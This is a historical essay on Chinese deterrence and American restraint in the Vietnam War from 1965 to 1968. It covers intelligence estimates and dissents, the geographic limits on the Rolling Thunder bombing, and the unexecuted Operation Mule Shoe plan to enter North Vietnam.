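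China also began to make the visible commitment that had been missing. INR traced the movement of Chinese army units into North Vietnam back to that month, June 1965. Allen Whiting, who ran INR's Far East office at the time, later argued in *The Chinese Calculus of Deterrence* (1975) that China let the Americans detect these troops, who wore regular uniforms and built a large base at Yen Bai, northwest of Hanoi. In 1950, by contrast, Chinese soldiers had crossed into Korea secretly and at night. The troops in North Vietnam repaired railways and were not an invasion force, but any American advance on Hanoi would now have run into them. China would then have had to avenge its dead or ignore them, so the deployment made it harder for China to back down than any editorial could.

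### American assurances

The Americans also sent signals, most consistently that they did not intend to conquer North Vietnam. In June 1964 Blair Seaborn, a Canadian diplomat acting for Washington, told the North Vietnamese premier in Hanoi that the United States wanted the North to stay within its own territory, and that American patience was running out. After the August air strikes Johnson said publicly that he sought "no wider war".

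Washington could also speak to Beijing directly. The two governments had no embassies in each other's capitals, but their ambassadors had met since 1955, first in Geneva and then in Warsaw. In 1962 the Americans used these talks to assure China that the United States would not support a Nationalist invasion from Taiwan. On February 24, 1965, as Johnson prepared to start Rolling Thunder, Ambassador John Moors Cabot told his Chinese counterpart, Wang Guoquan, that the United States did not want to take North Vietnam's territory or destroy the country.

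American planners also considered what their troop positions would suggest. The CIA's *Communist and Free World Reactions to a Possible US Course of Action* (July 23, 1965) examined an increase to about 175,000 American troops in the South. It assumed that commanders would place them so that no large force "threatened or appeared to threaten" the 17th parallel. The intelligence agencies expected Hanoi to worry about an invasion anyway, but to ask for Chinese combat troops only if an invasion seemed clearly imminent. Even without crossing the parallel, an American division camped just below it might therefore have helped to satisfy one of China's conditions for intervening.

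The intelligence agencies advised that announcing the increase piecemeal and in a low key might prevent a crisis atmosphere but would not basically change the communist powers' military reactions. Johnson announced it quietly, at a midday press conference. Given that advice, his wish to protect his domestic program explains the quiet announcement at least as well as a wish to avoid provoking China.

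### Was there a tacit understanding?

The two governments' statements were compatible. The United States would not invade North Vietnam or attack China, and China would not send its army into battle. The statements did not cover the bombing of the North or China's support troops, whom neither government emphasized in public. Hershberg and Chen argue that the signalling of 1965 helped each government see where the other would fight and helped prevent a second Sino-American war. Other historians have gone further and called the result a tacit agreement.

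The evidence for some such understanding is fairly good. Within a few weeks, Chinese officials said much the same thing about an invasion to a Burmese general, a Cambodian prince and a Japanese reporter, while the Americans gave matching assurances in Warsaw. Both governments then kept within these limits for three years, even as the fighting increased greatly.

But the record doesn't clearly show that each side held back because the other did, as an agreement would require. Johnson had his own reasons not to invade North Vietnam, and Mao had his own reasons not to fight the United States again. Each might have behaved the same way without any word from the other. The American assurance also described only present intentions, and American officials did not withdraw the threat to bomb Chinese bases.

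China's preparations suggested that it did not feel safe. In December 1965 INR told Rusk that China was building or reactivating five major airfields in its south and had moved half its stock of MiG-19 fighters there. China was also preparing its population for war. INR concluded that Beijing saw a serious chance of open involvement in 1966. The signals probably lowered the risk of a war by miscalculation, especially over an invasion. But both governments were still unsure about air raids near the border and about what the other might do if it began to lose.

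### The estimates of 1965

Washington set out its formal reading of China in Special National Intelligence Estimates (SNIEs), each of which gave the intelligence agencies' agreed judgment on one question. According to the historian John Prados in *State Department Intelligence in the Vietnam War*, a CIA office wrote a draft, the other agencies argued over it line by line, and an agency that still disagreed put its own view in a footnote. The agencies usually took a possible American action as given and assessed how the communist powers would respond.

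Four days after the raids resumed in February, the agencies completed SNIE 10-3-65, which appears in the State Department's *Communist Reactions to Possible US Actions* (1965). They thought China might send a limited number of soldiers to North Vietnam as "volunteers", the name it had used for its army in Korea. They judged that this would raise fears of a bigger war and challenge the Soviets to match it. A week later a supplement, the CIA's *Communist Reactions to Possible US Courses of Action Against North Vietnam* (1965), reported no sign that China was preparing for a substantial intervention. The agencies added that they could not be fully confident of detecting such preparations, and they had reason for caution because China's intervention in Korea had been a surprise.

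In April the State Department's *Intelligence Memorandum*, on the effect of sending more American troops, considered whether Hanoi and Beijing might choose that moment for an all-out confrontation, with North Vietnam invading the South and Chinese troops moving into the North. The agencies did not expect this, at least until the communists had seen how the Americans fought. The sharpest disagreement came in September, over the CIA's *Probable Communist Reactions to a US Course of Action* (1965), which examined a sudden and much heavier air campaign. The table sets these out with three other estimates that INR summarized in its 1969 review.

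| Estimate, 1965 | Assumed American action | Expected Chinese response | Dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 11, SNIE 10-3-65 | Sustained air attacks on the North | A "fair chance" of limited "volunteers" in the North; large ground forces unlikely | INR: chance of ground forces "considerably higher"; Chinese fighters "would probably" join in if raids reached the far north |
| February 18, SNIE 10-3/1-65 | A few more raids, then sustained attacks | Threats and menacing deployments; no substantial force at this stage | INR: raids on major targets could bring in Chinese fighters from Chinese bases |
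| April 22, memorandum | About 80,000 troops in the South, with bombing unchanged | Help for a stronger insurgency; no general showdown at first | None recorded |
| April 28, SNIE 10-5-65 | Non-nuclear air strikes on China | A major military response "somewhat more likely" than backing off | INR: "much more likely", and soon |
| June 2, SNIE 10-6-65 | Destruction of the North's fighters, bombers and missile sites | No use of Chinese bases to defend the North | INR: Chinese fighters would probably fly from them |
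| July 23, SNIE 10-9-65 | 175,000 troops; possibly strikes around Hanoi and Haiphong and on land routes from China | No open entry into combat under existing bombing; with the new strikes, an "about even" chance of air combat from Chinese bases | Military intelligence agencies and the National Security Agency (NSA): unlikely. INR: better than even |
| September 22, SNIE 10-11-65 | Near-simultaneous strikes on airfields, power plants, missile sites and transport routes | Air intervention unlikely; large ground intervention even less likely | NSA: air intervention about even. INR: rejected the whole estimate |
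| December 10, SNIE 10-12-65 | Heavier bombing and some 130,000 more troops, with the insurgents at some point clearly losing | Communist retrenchment more likely than escalation | INR: only slightly more likely, with a higher risk of Chinese entry; army intelligence shared its concern about heavier bombing |

None of these estimates assumed an American invasion of North Vietnam. The agencies disagreed mostly about Chinese aircraft and small contingents, in a war that stayed on the ground in the South and in the air over the North. Their judgment that China was unlikely to send large forces therefore did not apply to a march on Hanoi by American divisions.

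The wording also understates the disagreement. "About even" and "better than even" sound close, and under the rule of gain and loss either probability would be far higher than needed to deter a step of modest value, provided that Chinese entry would do serious harm. In July, INR and the CIA disagreed mainly about how serious that harm would be. According to the main text, even deliberate Chinese air attacks would not lead to much greater Chinese participation in the war. INR thought they "could not fail to lead to a wider war". An official who accepted INR's view therefore had to consider the risk of another war like Korea, rather than only the loss of some aircraft, as the CIA's view implied.

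### Why INR expected more from China

INR had only about a dozen analysts on Southeast Asia, but Whiting was already known for his book on China's entry into the Korean War. In 1962 his office had correctly forecast the first clashes of China's border war with India, the return to fighting after a lull, and where the fighting would end. He and Dorothy Avery, the bureau's main analyst on North Vietnam, gave more weight than the CIA did to what China was physically doing. Whiting was struck by new airfields in southwestern China whose locations made little sense except for fighting over North Vietnam.

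INR also read China's words differently. In April 1965 CIA analysts stressed that the talk of volunteers might be a bluff. INR replied that the more specific a threat became, the harder it would be for China not to carry it out. This is close to Cohen's test, used to predict China's behavior as well as to grade its statements. Everyone agreed that fear of American attack restrained China, but two months later INR argued that this restraint might disappear if the growing war made an attack look imminent whatever China did, because holding back would no longer protect it.

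In September INR applied similar reasoning to the proposed air campaign. It judged that striking the targets almost all at once would look like an assault on North Vietnam's ability to survive, and possibly like preparation for an invasion. It would also contradict what American officials had said in public and private about limited aims and about respecting the special sensitivity of Hanoi and Haiphong. Spreading strikes on the same targets out over time would provoke a milder reaction, though still a serious one. The other agencies expected heavier pressure to push Hanoi toward negotiation eventually, but INR expected it to destroy the assurances on which Chinese restraint partly depended.

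The weakness in INR's method was that it could treat almost any Chinese behavior as a warning. INR took loud threats as evidence of a deepening commitment. When Chinese political agitation died down in April, it suggested that the lull might be hiding preparations. That had been true in Korea, but reading both threats and quiet as warnings left few signs that could show the risk had fallen.

### Which agencies were right

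The sceptics were more accurate than INR on the question they disputed most. Chinese fighter planes never entered the battle over North Vietnam in the way INR expected, and China sent no infantry "volunteers" to fight the Americans. Whiting and Avery later conceded to Prados that they had perhaps gone too far.

INR was closer to the truth about what China was prepared to do. In September the main estimate doubted that Hanoi and Beijing had an agreed plan for Chinese air intervention, while INR was almost certain that they had discussed one. They had discussed it that spring, so the majority was wrong about how far their preparations had gone. But it was right that China would avoid an air war. China had backed out of air intervention in July and sent anti-aircraft and engineering troops instead, in numbers that every agency underestimated.

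Prados attributes much of China's restraint to the Cultural Revolution, the upheaval that Mao began in 1966, which INR could not have foreseen. The dates don't support this very well, because China told Hanoi in July 1965, almost a year before the upheaval started, that it would not send aircraft. The Cultural Revolution may help explain why China did not reconsider later, but the first and most important retreat needs another cause. Most likely, China was reluctant to expose its bases to American bombers, as the sceptics argued.

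The September dispute was never properly tested, because Johnson did not order the sudden campaign that the estimate described. He approved most of its targets a few at a time over the next two years, and China did not intervene. That outcome fits both INR's view that spacing out the strikes would soften China's reaction and the majority's view that China would have stayed out in any case.

INR's warnings of Chinese intervention may also have helped to prevent it. Hughes, the bureau's director, thought that constant disagreements among the intelligence agencies had discredited them with McNamara and probably with Johnson. But the main estimates described enough risk to encourage caution even without the dissenting footnotes. On February 19, 1965, McGeorge Bundy sent Johnson that month's two estimates and urged him to read them in full, writing that they suggested the wisdom of acting "in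 a measured and fitting way". Rusk, who in October 1950 had called a Chinese declaration of war improbable, opened many of his morning meetings with Hughes by asking, "Any sign of Chinese movement?"

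## The limits on the bombing of North Vietnam, 1965–1968

Rolling Thunder lasted more than three and a half years, and for much of that time Johnson barred his air commanders from bombing the targets they most wanted. He closed a strip along the Chinese border to American bombers almost entirely out of fear of China. His other limits had several causes, and China became a smaller factor in them as the war went on.

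### Graduated pressure

Graduated pressure used bombing to bargain with Hanoi. The first raids would hit minor targets to show that the United States was willing to attack the North. Later raids would hit more valuable targets farther north, slowly enough for Hanoi to see what was coming. Eventually Hanoi would decide that it stood to lose more in the North than it could gain in the South, and would cut its support for the insurgency or negotiate. At the end of July 1965, McNamara told Johnson that pressure depended less on the current level of bombing than on "the credible threat of future destruction". His memorandum appears in *The Air War in North Vietnam*, part of the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war compiled in the late 1960s.

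At a conference in Honolulu in April 1965, officials agreed not to "kill the hostage" by destroying what was valuable around Hanoi. They thought the offer to stop bombing mattered as much as the threat to continue, so they also planned for pauses. John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense, penciled "ratchet" beside a note on the bombing and its pauses, meaning that the pressure would ease at times but increase overall.

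The idea had several origins. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling had described force as a form of bargaining, in which the harm one side could still do mattered more than the harm it had already done. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy had started with a naval blockade and kept air strikes in reserve, and McNamara concluded that measured pressure could make a communist government back down. Walt Rostow, then the State Department's head of policy planning, argued that Ho Chi Minh now had factories to protect. Clodfelter (2015), a historian of the air war, describes the resulting assumption that Ho was a rational man who prized his country's meager industry and would abandon the Vietcong to save it.

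Schelling himself had doubts. According to Fred Kaplan's *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983), McNaughton asked him in 1964 what the bombing should try to make Hanoi do, and neither man could think of a good answer. Schelling thought such a campaign would work within three weeks or not at all.

Johnson's civilian advisers had doubts too. *The Rolling Thunder Program Begins*, part of the Pentagon Papers, quotes one assessment that the gradual program offered "some faint hope" of improving the situation. Civilian officials apparently accepted the military's view that gradual bombing would put less pressure on Hanoi than heavy bombing from the start. They still preferred gradual bombing because heavy bombing seemed far more likely to widen the war, would suggest larger aims than the United States had, would have unacceptable political consequences, and might throw away a chance to succeed with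 less violence. Of these reasons, only the risk of a wider war had much to do with China, and it applied to the Soviet Union too.

Escalating in small steps was also useful because Johnson did not know what China would tolerate. He could see how China reacted to each step before he took the next, and no single raid gave Beijing an obvious occasion to intervene.

### The Joint Chiefs' fast campaign

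The Joint Chiefs wanted what Poole (2012), in *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy 1965-1968*, calls "a swift, hard blow". In 1964 their planners listed 94 targets in North Vietnam, including airfields, bridges, railway yards, oil depots and factories. On November 23, the chiefs recommended destroying all of them rapidly. They expected the shock to weaken Hanoi's will and wanted to destroy its supplies before it could scatter them.

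They also worried less about China. In a March 1964 memorandum that Walton quotes, they judged that China was unlikely to send large ground units into North Vietnam in response to American action there, unless it was launching a campaign against all of Southeast Asia.

The chiefs kept proposing versions of this campaign after Johnson had chosen the slower one. By November 1965, their list had grown from 94 targets to about 240. Their plan that month would have hit the remaining oil depots and five power plants first, then the main airfields, the railways and roads, the ports, and military sites that included the defense ministry in Hanoi. They promised to destroy most of the significant fixed targets within three or four months.

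### The rules

Officials in Washington chose the fixed targets. Military commanders could propose them, but McNamara's office, the State Department and the White House had to approve each package, which covered one week at first and two weeks starting later in 1965. On armed reconnaissance missions, pilots searched for trucks, trains and boats and chose which to attack, but officials in Washington still set the area, the types of target and the maximum number of sorties (flights by one aircraft).

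On March 2, 1965, the first Rolling Thunder raid hit two minor targets just north of the demilitarized zone along the 17th parallel, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Rolling Thunder* (2005) recounts. That spring the planners concentrated on roads and railways south of the 20th parallel, about 70 miles short of Hanoi. By midsummer they had extended the bombing to 20°30', and by the end of the year pilots on armed reconnaissance could range north and west of Hanoi almost to China. They still had to stay out of these areas:

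- within 30 nautical miles (about 35 ordinary miles) of the center of Hanoi
- within 10 nautical miles (about 12 miles) of the center of Haiphong, the main port
- within 30 nautical miles of the Chinese border west of the 106th meridian, which runs just east of Hanoi
- within 25 nautical miles (about 29 miles) of the border east of that meridian

Washington also kept armed reconnaissance out of the whole northeast, where most of the railways and roads from China ran, and approved only a few fixed targets there. It banned mining ports and attacking the major northern airfields. B-52s, the Air Force's heavy bombers, had a very limited role over the North for much of the war. The U.S. Department of Defense's *To Hanoi and Back* attributes this to fear of Chinese intervention.

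These rules protected much of what the chiefs wanted to destroy. By the end of October 1965, American aircraft had struck 126 of the 240 targets then on the list. Of the remaining 114, 75 lay in the closed areas and another 29 elsewhere in the northeast. A CIA report found that the rules effectively shielded almost 80 percent of the country's modern industry and 75 percent of its people. Johnson could not raise the pressure much further without bombing the areas he had been avoiding.

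Johnson extended the bombing toward Hanoi and Haiphong slowly. In June 1966 he approved strikes on the main oil depots, including those near the two cities. By August, pilots could attack trucks and barges as close as five miles to Hanoi, according to the N.Z. Press Association wire report *Bombs Nearer to Hanoi*. But in December, after raids on Hanoi drew worldwide criticism over damage to civilian areas, Johnson barred attacks within 10 nautical miles of the city unless he personally authorized them, and set up a similar zone around Haiphong.

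The largest releases of new targets came in 1967. In February Johnson approved the aerial mining of inland waterways and an attack on the Thai Nguyen steelworks, north of Hanoi. In April American aircraft first bombed Haiphong's power plants and two airfields used by North Vietnam's fighters. In May they hit a power plant a mile from the center of Hanoi. Johnson approved 16 more fixed targets in August, six of them inside the Hanoi circle. In October he released Phuc Yen, the main fighter base, but he never approved the mining of the ports.

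| Year | Main changes in the limits | Attack sorties | Tons of bombs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965, from March | From the far south toward the Chinese buffer zone; Hanoi, Haiphong and most of the northeast closed | 25,000 | 63,000 |
| 1966 | Oil depots released in June; new zone around Hanoi in December | 79,000 | 136,000 |
| 1967 | Power plants, steelworks, airfields and inland waterways released | 108,000 | 226,000 |
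| 1968, to October | No attacks within 5 nautical miles of Hanoi and Haiphong from January, with exceptions; only the southern part of the country after March 31 | about 92,000 | about 218,000 |

The sorties and tonnages for 1965 to 1967 come from George Herring's *America's Longest War*. The 1968 figures are rougher. They are the whole-campaign totals from the reference website Library of War (304,000 sorties and about 643,000 tons) minus the figures for the earlier years. Counts also differ between sources, and one official tally for 1965 is only 33,000 tons.

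### The oil tanks at Haiphong

The argument over whether to bomb North Vietnam's fuel storage lasted about ten months. The country had no oil wells or refineries. In 1965 it imported about 170,000 metric tons of fuel, nearly all of it by tanker from the Black Sea, and Haiphong was the only port that could easily handle bulk deliveries. Thirteen sites held 97 percent of the country's storage capacity. By November American aircraft had struck four of them, but the other nine, including the large tank farm at Haiphong, were off limits.

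McNamara defended this restriction to the Senate in August 1965. He doubted that destroying the Haiphong fuel tanks would affect supplies in the South. General William Westmoreland, the American commander there, expected the communists to retaliate against the fuel dumps outside Saigon, which made up 80 percent of South Vietnam's fuel storage. McNamara also said there was a "real possibility" that the attack would substantially increase the risk of Chinese participation. The bombers would first have to deal with Phuc Yen airfield and the nearby missile sites, and he thought an operation that large might bring in Chinese ground troops.

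The chiefs asked for the oil depots again on September 2, and McNamara turned them down two weeks later, calling the proposal a dangerous escalation. In November they submitted a detailed plan for all nine sites, which required 336 strike aircraft and 80 more to suppress anti-aircraft fire. They expected to lose no more than ten aircraft and to cause fewer than 50 civilian casualties.

McNamara asked the intelligence agencies for their view. On November 27 the CIA's Board of National Estimates judged that Hanoi might ask China for fighters to defend the oil depots but that China would probably refuse. In a second estimate, on December 28, the CIA found that neither China nor the Soviet Union was likely to intervene over attacks on the depots. These estimates considerably weakened the argument that bombing the depots risked Chinese intervention, but Johnson did not approve the raid for another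 five months.

The delays then had other causes. On December 24 Johnson had begun what became a 37-day pause in all bombing of the North, and officials did not want to follow a peace offer with a spectacular attack. George Ball was still warning in January that resuming the bombing at all could lead to war with China. In late March McNamara recommended striking seven of the nine sites, but Johnson put off the decision because of political turmoil in South Vietnam. He decided in favor of the strikes around the end of May. Harold Wilson, the British prime minister, urged him to reconsider, and Rusk asked him to wait until Chester Ronning, a Canadian diplomat, had visited Hanoi. The order went out on June 22. Bad weather postponed the raid and Washington canceled it after a press leak, but American aircraft struck on June 29.

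China did not intervene. By August 1, 1966, American intelligence estimated that the raids had destroyed 70 percent of North Vietnam's large fuel storage capacity but only 7 percent of its dispersed storage. Photographs had shown the North Vietnamese burying groups of small fuel tanks around Hanoi as early as August 1965, almost a year before the raids. In September 1966 the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency reported no sign of fuel shortages.

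Fear of China was one of the main reasons for rejecting this target in 1965 but a minor one in the final months of delay. McNamara's public reasons also varied with the question. When members of Congress asked him whether the United States was sparing vital installations to avoid a wider war, he sometimes answered that those installations had little to do with the insurgency. His private papers are better evidence that he took China seriously. In July 1965 he warned Johnson that a much larger campaign risked "confrontations" with China and the Soviet Union.

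Even in private, McNamara's caution varied. On July 1 he drafted a proposal to mine Haiphong and destroy the bridges on the routes from China. By July 20, after a trip to Saigon, he proposed mining only as a possible reprisal for an especially damaging communist attack. The Pentagon Papers suggest that he may have learned in between that Johnson would not accept such a drastic step, though the surviving documents do not prove it. If so, Johnson's caution restrained the bombing more than McNamara's did.

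### Which limits China explains

The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Sanctuaries and Bombing Halts* explains the areas closed to bombing around Hanoi and Haiphong and along the Chinese border as measures to keep Chinese or Soviet forces out of the war. This explanation is right about the border but incomplete about the cities.

The buffer zone along the Chinese border is the one limit that only the fear of Chinese intervention explains. It contained no large cities or ports used by Soviet ships. It covered part of the railways and roads that brought in Chinese and Soviet supplies, so a planner thinking only about supply would have wanted to bomb it. Its width also makes sense as a margin for error. A bomber flying at 480 knots covers 30 nautical miles in less than four minutes, and in August 1967 China shot down two American aircraft that had strayed across the border.

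A military paper from the winter of 1965–66, which the CIA released as *Item III 'The Rolling Thunder Attack'* (2002), objects that the 30-mile buffer was "not acknowledged as a military requirement". But when the Joint Chiefs proposed much heavier bombing in January 1966, they kept a 20-mile strip along the border. At that stage they accepted a buffer but disagreed with McNamara about its width.

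The ban on mining North Vietnam's ports owed more to concern about the Soviet Union than about China. In 1965 officials rejected mining partly because of how China might respond, and Walton counts the ban among China's successes in deterrence. But Soviet ships used Haiphong, and by 1967 most of the recorded objections concerned the Soviet reaction. That February the American ambassador in Moscow, Llewellyn Thompson, reported that the Soviets would react "extremely adversely" to mining, according to the Pentagon Papers' summary. In May the CIA opposed mining as too provocative to the Soviets.

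The zones around Hanoi and Haiphong had more causes than the other limits. According to bargaining theory, the United States had to spare the cities so that it could keep threatening to destroy them. Bombing near the Soviet ships in Haiphong or the missiles around Hanoi risked killing Soviet personnel, and attacks on the nearby airfields might have brought in Chinese fighters. Public and diplomatic pressure clearly explains the new circular zone of December 1966. Johnson imposed it after bombing damaged civilian areas in Hanoi, when contacts with North Vietnam through Polish diplomats had looked promising. In February 1968 Paul Warnke, a Defense Department official, opposed shrinking the zones because of the danger to civilians.

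Johnson's domestic program, the Great Society, explains why he escalated quietly better than it explains the limits on the bombing. He wanted Congress to pass and fund laws on health, education and poverty, and a dramatic air offensive in early 1965 might have started a debate about the war and its cost, so he had good reason to start small and say little. But this gave him no reason to spare the area near the Chinese border rather than some other area, and by 1967 the limits were a political problem because conservatives in Congress were attacking them.

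Walton suggests that American leaders in a sense "wanted" to be deterred, since the Chinese threat let them reject options they already disliked. That seems fair for the pace of the bombing, which most civilian advisers probably wanted to keep slow anyway. It is less persuasive for the strip along the Chinese border, which they had little reason to spare apart from the risk of Chinese intervention.

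A State Department paper of October 1965 also warned that heavier bombing could force a crisis too soon, while Hanoi still expected to win in the South. Hanoi might then accept more Chinese or Soviet involvement rather than negotiate. By this argument, Johnson should bomb slowly until the ground war had made Hanoi pessimistic, even if China itself was not eager to fight.

By 1968 fear of China had become a much weaker reason to limit the bombing. On February 29 William Bundy, the assistant secretary of state for East Asia, reviewed the options after the Tet Offensive, including all-out bombing and the mining of the harbors. He foresaw no unacceptable Chinese or Soviet reaction to any of them except an invasion of the North. Thompson disagreed about the Soviets, warning the next day that serious escalation outside South Vietnam would bring a strong response from Moscow. Johnson did not mine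 the harbors, and on March 31 he limited the bombing to the southern part of North Vietnam. Since one of his senior advisers on Asia no longer expected all-out bombing or mining to bring China into the war, other reasons must have mattered more, including doubts about what bombing could achieve and the hope of starting talks.

### Did the limits cost the United States results?

By the summer of 1967, the Joint Chiefs had powerful allies in Congress. From August 9 to 25, a Senate subcommittee under John Stennis of Mississippi heard testimony on the air war from senior commanders and then from McNamara. Johnson released his 16 new targets on the day the hearings opened, so political pressure may have influenced his decision as much as any new judgment about China.

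In *Air War Against North Vietnam* (1967), the Preparedness Investigating Subcommittee blamed civilians for the bombing's disappointing results. It argued that "gradualism" and excessive controls had "shackled the true potential of airpower", and that the slow pace had let North Vietnam build the world's most formidable anti-aircraft defenses. The senators knew that some supporters of gradualism feared a confrontation with China and the Soviet Union. They wanted Johnson to take the risks anyway, and argued that he could not in good conscience ask ground troops to keep fighting unless he did.

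There is strong evidence that Hanoi used the time to disperse its oil and build up a system of anti-aircraft guns and Soviet missiles. In late May 1965, Washington ordered pilots to avoid the missile sites, and in July a missile shot down an American fighter. Washington did not authorize an attack on a missile facility inside the 30-mile circle around Hanoi until around the beginning of November. By Library of War's count, the United States lost 922 aircraft in the whole campaign, and some of the crews probably died because of these delays.

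But the senators had a much weaker case that faster bombing would have changed the war in the South. McNamara testified that he had already authorized strikes on 302 of the 359 targets the chiefs then recommended, and that hitting the other 57 would not stop the flow of supplies. The CIA said in December 1965 that the communist forces in the South needed only about 12 tons of supplies a day from outside, none of it fuel. Five trucks could have carried that much, at two and a half tons each. According to an intelligence estimate of February 1966, shutting down North Vietnam's industry would have little effect on the insurgency because the North made so little of what it sent south.

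Clodfelter's 1987 dissertation on the air campaigns against North Vietnam, *Air Power and Limited War*, separates the aims Johnson pursued by using force, chiefly an independent South Vietnam, from those he could meet only by limiting it, such as keeping China out of the war and protecting the Great Society. Clodfelter accepts that the second group of aims restricted the bombing, but he doubts that lifting the restrictions would have made it decisive while the communists fought a guerrilla war. His main reason is that they fought on average about one day a month between 1965 and 1968, so they did not depend on a large daily flow of supplies that bombers could cut.

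The political scientist Robert Pape reaches a similar conclusion in *Bombing to Win* (1996), his study of coercion by air power. He argues that bombing coerces a government when it stops that government's forces from carrying out their strategy. A conventional army on the offensive is vulnerable to this because it uses fuel and ammunition quickly, while guerrillas who can choose when to fight are much less so. Pape also points out that Rolling Thunder grew from a campaign of small threats into attacks on supply routes, oil and industry, and that none of these made Hanoi give way.

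The 1967 raids on North Vietnam's power plants support his argument. By late May they had knocked out 87 percent of the country's generating capacity, according to the CIA. Two weeks earlier, the agency had reported that the bombing had not broken morale or seriously reduced the country's ability to support the war. A defender of the fast campaign can reply that Hanoi had had two years to prepare for these losses, and that the same strikes would have been a much greater shock in the spring of 1965. Nobody can test this, because Johnson never tried it. But the shock alone would have had to break Hanoi's will, since destroying the power plants and factories would barely have affected the supplies its forces in the South needed.

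If Clodfelter and Pape are right, the limits led to the loss of American aircraft and crews but probably did not prevent a victory. In that case, caution about China was easier to justify than the senators believed, because heavier bombing offered little gain to justify even a small risk of a second war with China.

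## Why the United States never invaded North Vietnam

An invasion of the North was the one American action that China had fairly clearly threatened to meet with its own army. Johnson never ordered an invasion, and the Joint Chiefs seem never to have formally requested one, although they and others planned raids and landings just north of the 17th parallel.

### The July 1965 meetings

Between July 21 and 27, 1965, Johnson and his advisers decided how many more troops to send to South Vietnam. McNamara wanted to send at least another 100,000 by the end of the year and call up about 235,000 reservists to rebuild the forces at home.

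An invasion of the North came up early in the first meeting, before Johnson entered the room. According to the State Department's *Notes of Meeting*, McNamara worried that Hanoi might mistake the build-up for an invasion force. South Vietnam's new prime minister, Nguyen Cao Ky, was calling for a march north, and McNamara said that American actions had to show that Washington did not share Ky's aim. McGeorge Bundy answered that public statements would make this clear, and nobody argued for keeping the option of an invasion open.

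Johnson asked why Ho Chi Minh would not match every 100,000 Americans with another 100,000 men. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, gave even odds that more northern troops would come, but said Ho would be "foolhardy" to send a quarter of his army south because that would leave the North too exposed. Wheeler's argument depended on the possibility of an American invasion, but McNamara and Bundy wanted to assure Hanoi that the United States would not invade.

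George Ball argued for letting South Vietnam go. He saw a great danger of Chinese intervention and predicted that rising American casualties would create very great pressure to strike at the "jugular" of North Vietnam. Rusk, who supported the build-up, expected heavy American casualties only if the Chinese intervened.

President Johnson met the Joint Chiefs the next day. According to notes taken by his aide Jack Valenti, he asked whether sending hundreds of thousands of American troops and spending billions of dollars would bring in China and the Soviet Union. General Harold Johnson, the Army chief of staff, did not think so. The president replied that MacArthur hadn't thought so either. The general said that Vietnam was not comparable to Korea, but conceded that China had plenty of divisions to send. Asked what the United States would do then, he was silent for some time before answering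 that it would be "another ball game". McNamara estimated that stopping 31 Chinese divisions would take 300,000 men on top of those fighting the Vietcong.

The president was asking about a build-up in the South, which the intelligence agencies did not expect to bring China openly into the war. If he feared that even this might bring China in, he must have considered an invasion of the North much more dangerous.

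In *Johnson Recalls His Decision to Commit Troops (1965)*, Johnson lists five options he gave his advisers. The United States could use the Strategic Air Command to force North Vietnam to submit, withdraw, keep its current strength and slowly lose, go on a war footing by calling up reserves and declaring a state of emergency, or quietly give the commanders the men they wanted. Johnson chose the last. He rejected the war footing partly because he thought Hanoi would respond by asking China and the Soviet Union for more help. He also recalls a warning from his friend Clark Clifford, a Washington lawyer, that China would send volunteers if North Vietnam ran out of men.

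None of the five choices was a ground invasion. The new action against the North that Johnson and his advisers debated on July 26 was an air strike on two missile sites. Johnson discussed it by telephone with Senator Richard Russell between meetings (*Lyndon Johnson and Richard Russell on 26 July 1965*, Presidential Recordings Digital Edition). In June, McNamara had told Johnson privately that he had "a very definite limitation on commitment in mind" and that the chiefs did not (*Lyndon Johnson and Robert McNamara on 10 June 1965*, Presidential Recordings Digital Edition). The July decision did not settle this difference, how far the build-up would go, or what the United States would do if the larger force failed.

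### What the chiefs asked for in 1965

A month later the chiefs sent McNamara a plan for the whole war, which appears in the State Department's *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara* (1965). It gave equal priority to making Hanoi stop supporting the insurgency, defeating the Vietcong in the South, and deterring China or defeating it if it intervened. The chiefs proposed heavier air attacks on the North and mining its ports. They also wanted "land, naval, and air actions" against the infiltration routes, including those across the demilitarized zone, so the plan allowed for raids. But it included no force to invade the North, and its stated aim, a stable noncommunist South Vietnam, did not require overthrowing the government in Hanoi.

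The Joint Chiefs thought Johnson's slow escalation made Chinese entry more likely. They argued that if both sides increased their efforts in step, the Soviets and Chinese might gradually enter the war, first with supplies and later with troops. Although the chiefs pressed hardest for escalation, they also wanted bases in Thailand and forces held in reserve in the western Pacific in case China attacked. Those reserves left fewer forces for any operation in North Vietnam.

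McNamara opposed the plan's heavier bombing, so in November the chiefs appealed directly to Johnson, according to *The Day It Became the Longest War*, a History News Network recollection by an officer on the Navy chief's staff. They asked to bomb Hanoi and mine the harbors. They were also thinking of Korea, and did not propose an invasion.

### Operation Mule Shoe

The most detailed known plan for entering the North dates from the spring of 1967. On March 6 Wheeler ordered a study of what became Operation Mule Shoe, a two-week incursion into the narrow southern part of North Vietnam. Colonel George Viney compiled the study, and The VVA Veteran (2022), a veterans' magazine, describes the plan from a book by his grandson. American troops would block the roads, destroy supplies and leave before Hanoi could mass forces against them. Wheeler had hinted early on at keeping some territory to bargain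 with, but the president's concern about a Chinese ground attack ruled that out.

Even this short operation required four divisions. One, probably the 3rd Marine Division, would attack through the demilitarized zone. The 82nd Airborne Division would parachute in south of Dong Hoi, and a third division would land by helicopter between the mountains and the coastal plain. A new Marine division would come ashore and sweep south to meet the first.

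The planners had trouble finding enough ships and troops. They had considered landing two divisions from the sea, but two-thirds of the Navy's large landing craft in the Pacific were already supplying the war, so they cut the landing to one division. They had been told to leave American commitments elsewhere unchanged and not to call up reserves, but the only troops they could find for the landing were units Johnson would have to mobilize or units meant to reinforce Europe against a Soviet attack. In April the chiefs recommended activating nine more divisions, about as many as the United States then had in South Vietnam.

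The study projected 144 Americans killed and 900 wounded each day, and 10,440 casualties in all, which is ten days at that rate. Mule Shoe would have killed about 1,000 Americans a week at that rate, compared with 543 in the worst week of the war, in February 1968.

The chiefs heard the results on June 23. The operation would have been the first division-sized air landing since the Second World War and would have tied up almost every large transport plane in Vietnam. General Johnson, who had told the president two years earlier that China would probably stay out, argued with Wheeler for several hours, while the other chiefs approved the concept. Wheeler concluded that he needed the chiefs' unanimous support to take the plan to a president so unwilling to challenge China, so he never formally proposed it.

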